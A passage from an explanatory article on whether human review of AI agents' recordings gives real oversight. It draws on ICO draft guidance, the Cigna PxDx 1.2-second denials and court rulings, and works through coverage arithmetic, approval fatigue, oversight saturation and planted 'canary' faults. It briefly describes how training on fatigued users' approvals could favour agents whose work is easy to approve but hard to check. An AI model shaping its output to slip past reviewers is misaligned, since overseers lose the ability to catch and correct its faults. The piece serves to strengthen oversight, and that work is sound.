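They should do this for every decision, before it takes effect. The ICO rules out occasional spot checks because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. This guidance is still a draft. The ICO was consulting on it in 2026 and plans to use it in a statutory code, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

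Of these rules, the UK draft comes closest to setting an amount of review, because it calls for people to review 100 percent of significant decisions. That figure covers decisions, not hours of recording, and the draft sets no minimum time for each one. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager passes the test by reviewing an employee's attendance data before deciding whether to issue a warning, without watching any recording. A team that watched all 800 of the illustrative company's recorded hours the next morning would fail the same test, because the decisions would already have taken effect.

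The regulator has also found that people can sign off on decisions without properly reviewing them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated hiring tools, describes a manager who studies the candidates a system has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager was trained to review every score.

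A company whose agents refused insurance claims would have a similar problem if people looked only at the refusals a monitor had flagged, because no person would have been involved in the others. The company could still automate such decisions openly, subject to legal restrictions and safeguards such as letting customers contest a decision.

EPIC, a US privacy group, told the ICO that its narrow scope leaves a loophole, because a person can press a button while the machine makes every decision that matters. The ICO's written criteria do exclude this, but it is harder to prove whether a reviewer met them, since a record of approvals looks the same whether or not the reviewer read anything.

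### Cigna's reported 1.2-second reviews

The average time spent on each case can show that a review was probably nominal. In 2023, for example, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The software behind the denials, called PxDx, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, according to former employees. One said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

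One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours a day over 40 days, each claim would have received only 9.5 seconds, which isn't long enough to read a patient's file. This estimate doesn't depend on the 1.2-second average. Cigna also gave its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had handled, which doesn't encourage careful review.

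Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said patients had received their care before the review. ProPublica also reported that the company complained of "mischaracterizations" after publication. In court, Cigna called the article misleading and inflammatory and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

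A fast denial can still be correct, because a doctor may not need long to confirm a result if the software applied a sound rule. But in that case the doctor has only signed a decision the software made. A small number of complaints wouldn't show that the denials were right, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal.

#### What the courts have decided

Customers sued Cigna over PxDx in 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide because they used the software to deny claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the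 plain language of the plans.

The judge also relied on the reported review time. California law allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the customers alleged, couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

This doesn't establish that the reviews were nominal. A judge considering a request to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, as Courthouse News explains. Cigna also won part of the argument by presenting evidence that PxDx hadn't handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, who therefore couldn't sue over its use.

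In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. Another plaintiff had dropped out, leaving two, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In the same filing, the parties proposed March 2027 as the end of arguments over whether the case could become a class action. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. The seconds-per-case figure has helped a lawsuit survive its first challenge, but it has not been tested at trial.

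#### The same calculation for agents' recordings

Anyone who knows a company's staffing can make this calculation for its agents:

seconds available per item = reviewers × hours of reviewing × 3,600 ÷ items

The illustrative company has five reviewers who each review for six hours a day, or 108,000 seconds between them. If they reviewed all 1,600 half-hour sessions, each session would get about 68 seconds, although a proper review takes 45 minutes. If the same work were divided into 32,000 tasks of 90 seconds, each task would get 3.4 seconds. A customer who was told that people had reviewed every task could therefore reject the claim without watching any recordings.

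The calculation can identify a review that was too quick to be real, but it can't confirm that a longer one was effective, because a reviewer can spend 45 minutes on a session and still miss the fault.

### A test for each purpose

The company's reason for watching recordings determines when watching them becomes pointless. Five reviewers may be far too few for one purpose and plenty for another.

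#### Preventing harm

Replay has no chance of preventing an irreversible act, even if reviewers watch every recording.

Live viewing does only slightly better. If the five reviewers each watched one agent at a time for six hours, they would see 30 of the day's 800 hours, or 3.75 percent. At a detection rate of 0.5, they would notice about 1.9 percent of faults and would still have to press the stop button in time.

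The company would stop far more wrong payments if the software held every payment until someone approved it. Suppose again that 160 of the day's sessions involve one payment each, and that checking a payment against its invoice takes two minutes. One reviewer could check all 160 in 5 hours and 20 minutes. If that reviewer noticed half of the wrong payments, the company would stop 50 percent of them instead of 1.9 percent.

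The whole team could approve up to 900 payments a day at this speed, or nine per agent. Beyond that, payments would have to wait or reviewers would have to rush. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests stop reading them, so the practical limit may be lower.

#### Catching incidents

Catching incidents becomes unrealistic as effective coverage, e, approaches zero. How close is too close depends on how many incidents the company can tolerate before it learns of the problem. If it wants a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the first k independent incidents, it needs

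e ≥ 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The table applies this to 800 recorded hours a day, with random review, a detection rate of 0.5 and four recorded hours per reviewer.

| Incidents the company can tolerate | Effective coverage needed | Share of footage to watch | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Impossible | — |
| 5 | 45% | 90% | 181 |
| 20 | 14% | 28% | 56 |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 12 |
| 239 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 5 |

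If the company can tolerate at most four incidents, no amount of watching is enough, because reviewers miss half of the incidents in the recordings they watch. With five reviewers, random review fails this test for any kind of incident that the company can't tolerate happening 239 times. It therefore fails for leaks of medical records, though perhaps not for misspelled addresses.

The illustrative monitor, which helps reviewers find 3 of the 8 daily faults, would reduce the 239 incidents to 7. This assumes that it is as good at flagging the incident in question as at flagging other faults.

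Reviewers also have to find the incident while somebody can still limit the damage.

#### Estimating fault rates

A random sample can show how common faults are even when reviewers watch a very small share of sessions. The precision of that estimate is limited by how many sessions they can watch before the agents change. Suppose the company replaces its agents' model every 60 working days. Reviewers can watch 2,400 sessions in that time. If they find no faults, they can rule out only fault rates above about one session in 400.

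An estimate can also be badly wrong when coverage is high, for example if reviewers watch half of all sessions but choose the short ones, or if nobody has measured how many faults they miss.

#### Reconstructing events

Reconstructing what happened doesn't require anyone to watch recordings routinely, but it fails if the recording is missing, incomplete or deleted too early. One Cigna patient had a blood test in the autumn of 2021, and seven months passed before an independent reviewer decided it had been necessary. If the company had kept recordings for only 60 days, as the IRS does with its calls, they would have been deleted by then.

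A company may say its recordings are for oversight when they serve only this purpose. That can be a good reason to keep them, but the company shouldn't describe them as a way to prevent harm.

### Arguments over human review

Some critics think review in name only is worse than none. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies then make faulty systems seem acceptable. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before it adopts the system.

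Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An employee could end up in this position if a log lists their name beside an agent that ran for hours while they were in meetings.

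Imperfect reviewers still catch faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, but Green's objection holds if managers approve a riskier system because they think people are watching it. If the illustrative company gave its agents access to the payment system because it relied on a review that catches 1.25 percent of faults, it could easily be worse off than with no reviewers and no payment access. Measuring the detection rate before granting access would largely answer the objection.

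#### Reviewers who lose their skills

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. People who stop doing a task forget how to do it well, and they lose track of the context they would need to step in. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators get the least practice at the tasks they must take over when the machine fails.

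The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever looks fluent, the training could favour agents whose work is easy to approve and hard to check.

The paper argues that people can't be counted on to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise, often in long sequences. It also argues that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference from search engines is real, but much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from people's own reports and from studies of other activities, such as writing essays with AI. Nobody has shown how quickly reviewers of recordings lose their skill.

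Some of the proposed remedies take little enough time to try anyway. If each reviewer spent half a day a week doing the agents' work by hand, the illustrative company's coverage would fall from 2.5 to 2.25 percent. Reviewers could also write down their own verdict before opening the AI-written summary, so that the summary couldn't influence it.

#### Oversight that runs out of capacity

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Saturation can arrive suddenly. With 100 agents, the illustrative monitor's flags take up 19 of the team's 20 hours, so a 106th agent would give reviewers more than they have time to watch, and nothing on the agents' side would show that this had happened.

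Reid and colleagues focus mainly on failures that arise when agents interact. Suppose one agent increases an order because stock looks low, and another takes the larger order as a sign of demand and increases the next one. Each session may look sensible to a reviewer who watches it on its own. If the second agent belongs to a supplier, the company running the first won't have the second agent's recording.

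#### Relying on samples and monitors

Others would accept that people can't watch everything and would plan around that limit. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports this view from security specialists who expect companies to run thousands of agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas people only had to give older software commands.

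The best argument for this approach is that it finds far more faults with the same staff. But the company comes to depend on software whose mistakes it rarely sees, particularly when an agent enters a wrong figure without any sign of uncertainty. The approach also doesn't meet the ICO's standard for significant decisions about people, however well the monitor works. Sampling and monitoring therefore suit reversible work better than work where each mistake seriously harms someone.

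#### Limiting the number of agents

A company could instead run only as many agents as its reviewers can handle. With reviewer capacity K and h active hours per agent, the number of agents it can run at coverage c is

N = K ÷ (c × h)

The team in the example could watch everything that two agents did, or half of what five did. The case for limiting the number of agents is that the company controls that number directly, whereas it can't make people much more attentive. A limit would also force managers to consider the cost of review before they add agents.

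However, two agents would be of little use to a company that needs 100. A limit on agents is also crude because it treats an agent that sorts files the same as one that moves money. It seems better to limit the number of irreversible actions. The company could keep its 100 agents and let them make no more payments than people can properly approve, which would be 900 a day at two minutes per approval.

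### What an honest statement would disclose

A company that offers review as a safeguard should report how much reviewing it does. The example below covers 20 working days at the illustrative company, with no monitor in use. Its reviewers spent part of their time on 40 sessions in which the company had planted a fault to test them.

| Item | Illustrative result |
|---|---|
| Recorded hours produced | 16,000 |
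| Recorded hours watched, excluding tests | 380 (2.4%) |
| How the company chose them | At random |
| Planted faults that reviewers found | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Effective coverage | 1.2% |
| Longest delay before review | 1 working day |
| Faults found in ordinary sessions | 2 |
| Actions taken | Recovered one payment, corrected one instruction for all agents |

Leaving out any of these could mislead customers. If agents produced 16,000 hours of recordings last month, a company that reports only that its staff reviewed 380 hours will seem more thorough than it was. Customers need to know the delay to judge whether anyone could have reversed a mistake. They need to know what actions followed to judge whether reviewers have any power, since a team that finds faults month after month without changing anything provides little oversight.

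The company also has to define "watched", or it could count every recording that somebody opened. If it uses a monitor to flag sessions for review, it should report flagged and random sessions separately, because only the random ones show how common faults are. It should also say how much of their work the agents did through direct tool calls, which the recordings don't show.

### Measuring detection with planted faults

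Somebody outside the review team should prepare the planted faults and add them to the reviewers' queue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls such items canaries, and suggests that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

The company can plant a fault without editing any video by changing the instruction shown to the reviewer. For example, if an agent correctly paid an invoice for $4,310 in a real session, the company can show the reviewer an instruction to pay $4,130, so that the payment looks wrong. For other kinds of fault, such as an email to the wrong person, staff can run an agent in a test copy of the software and tell it to make the mistake. They need to keep a list of every planted fault so that nobody tries to recover money because of one or counts it in the real fault rate.

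Planting only a few faults gives a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers find half of the planted faults, the 95 percent margin of error is about 31 percentage points with 10 faults, 15 with 40 and 10 with 100. In the example above, the true detection rate could be between 35 and 65 percent, so effective coverage could be between 0.8 and 1.5 percent.

Planting more faults makes the estimate more precise but can make it too high. If one ordinary session in 200 contains a fault, adding 40 faulty sessions to a month's 800 raises the share to about one in 19. Reviewers who see faults that often will probably catch a larger share of them than usual. To keep planted faults as rare as real ones, the company could add only four a month and would need ten months to collect 40 results. A reasonable compromise is to plant them more often, report how often, and treat the result as an upper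 estimate.

A second check uses real faults. Suppose another reviewer independently watches sessions the first has already reviewed and finds 10 faults, 5 of which the first had also found. The first reviewer's estimated detection rate is then about 50 percent. This estimate is probably too high as well, because neither reviewer can count the faults both missed.

The results also depend on how the company uses them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could turn the data into performance scores. If reviewers' pay depended on finding planted faults, they would have a strong reason to learn to recognize them, for example by a repeated invoice number. Their scores could then rise while they missed as many real faults as before.
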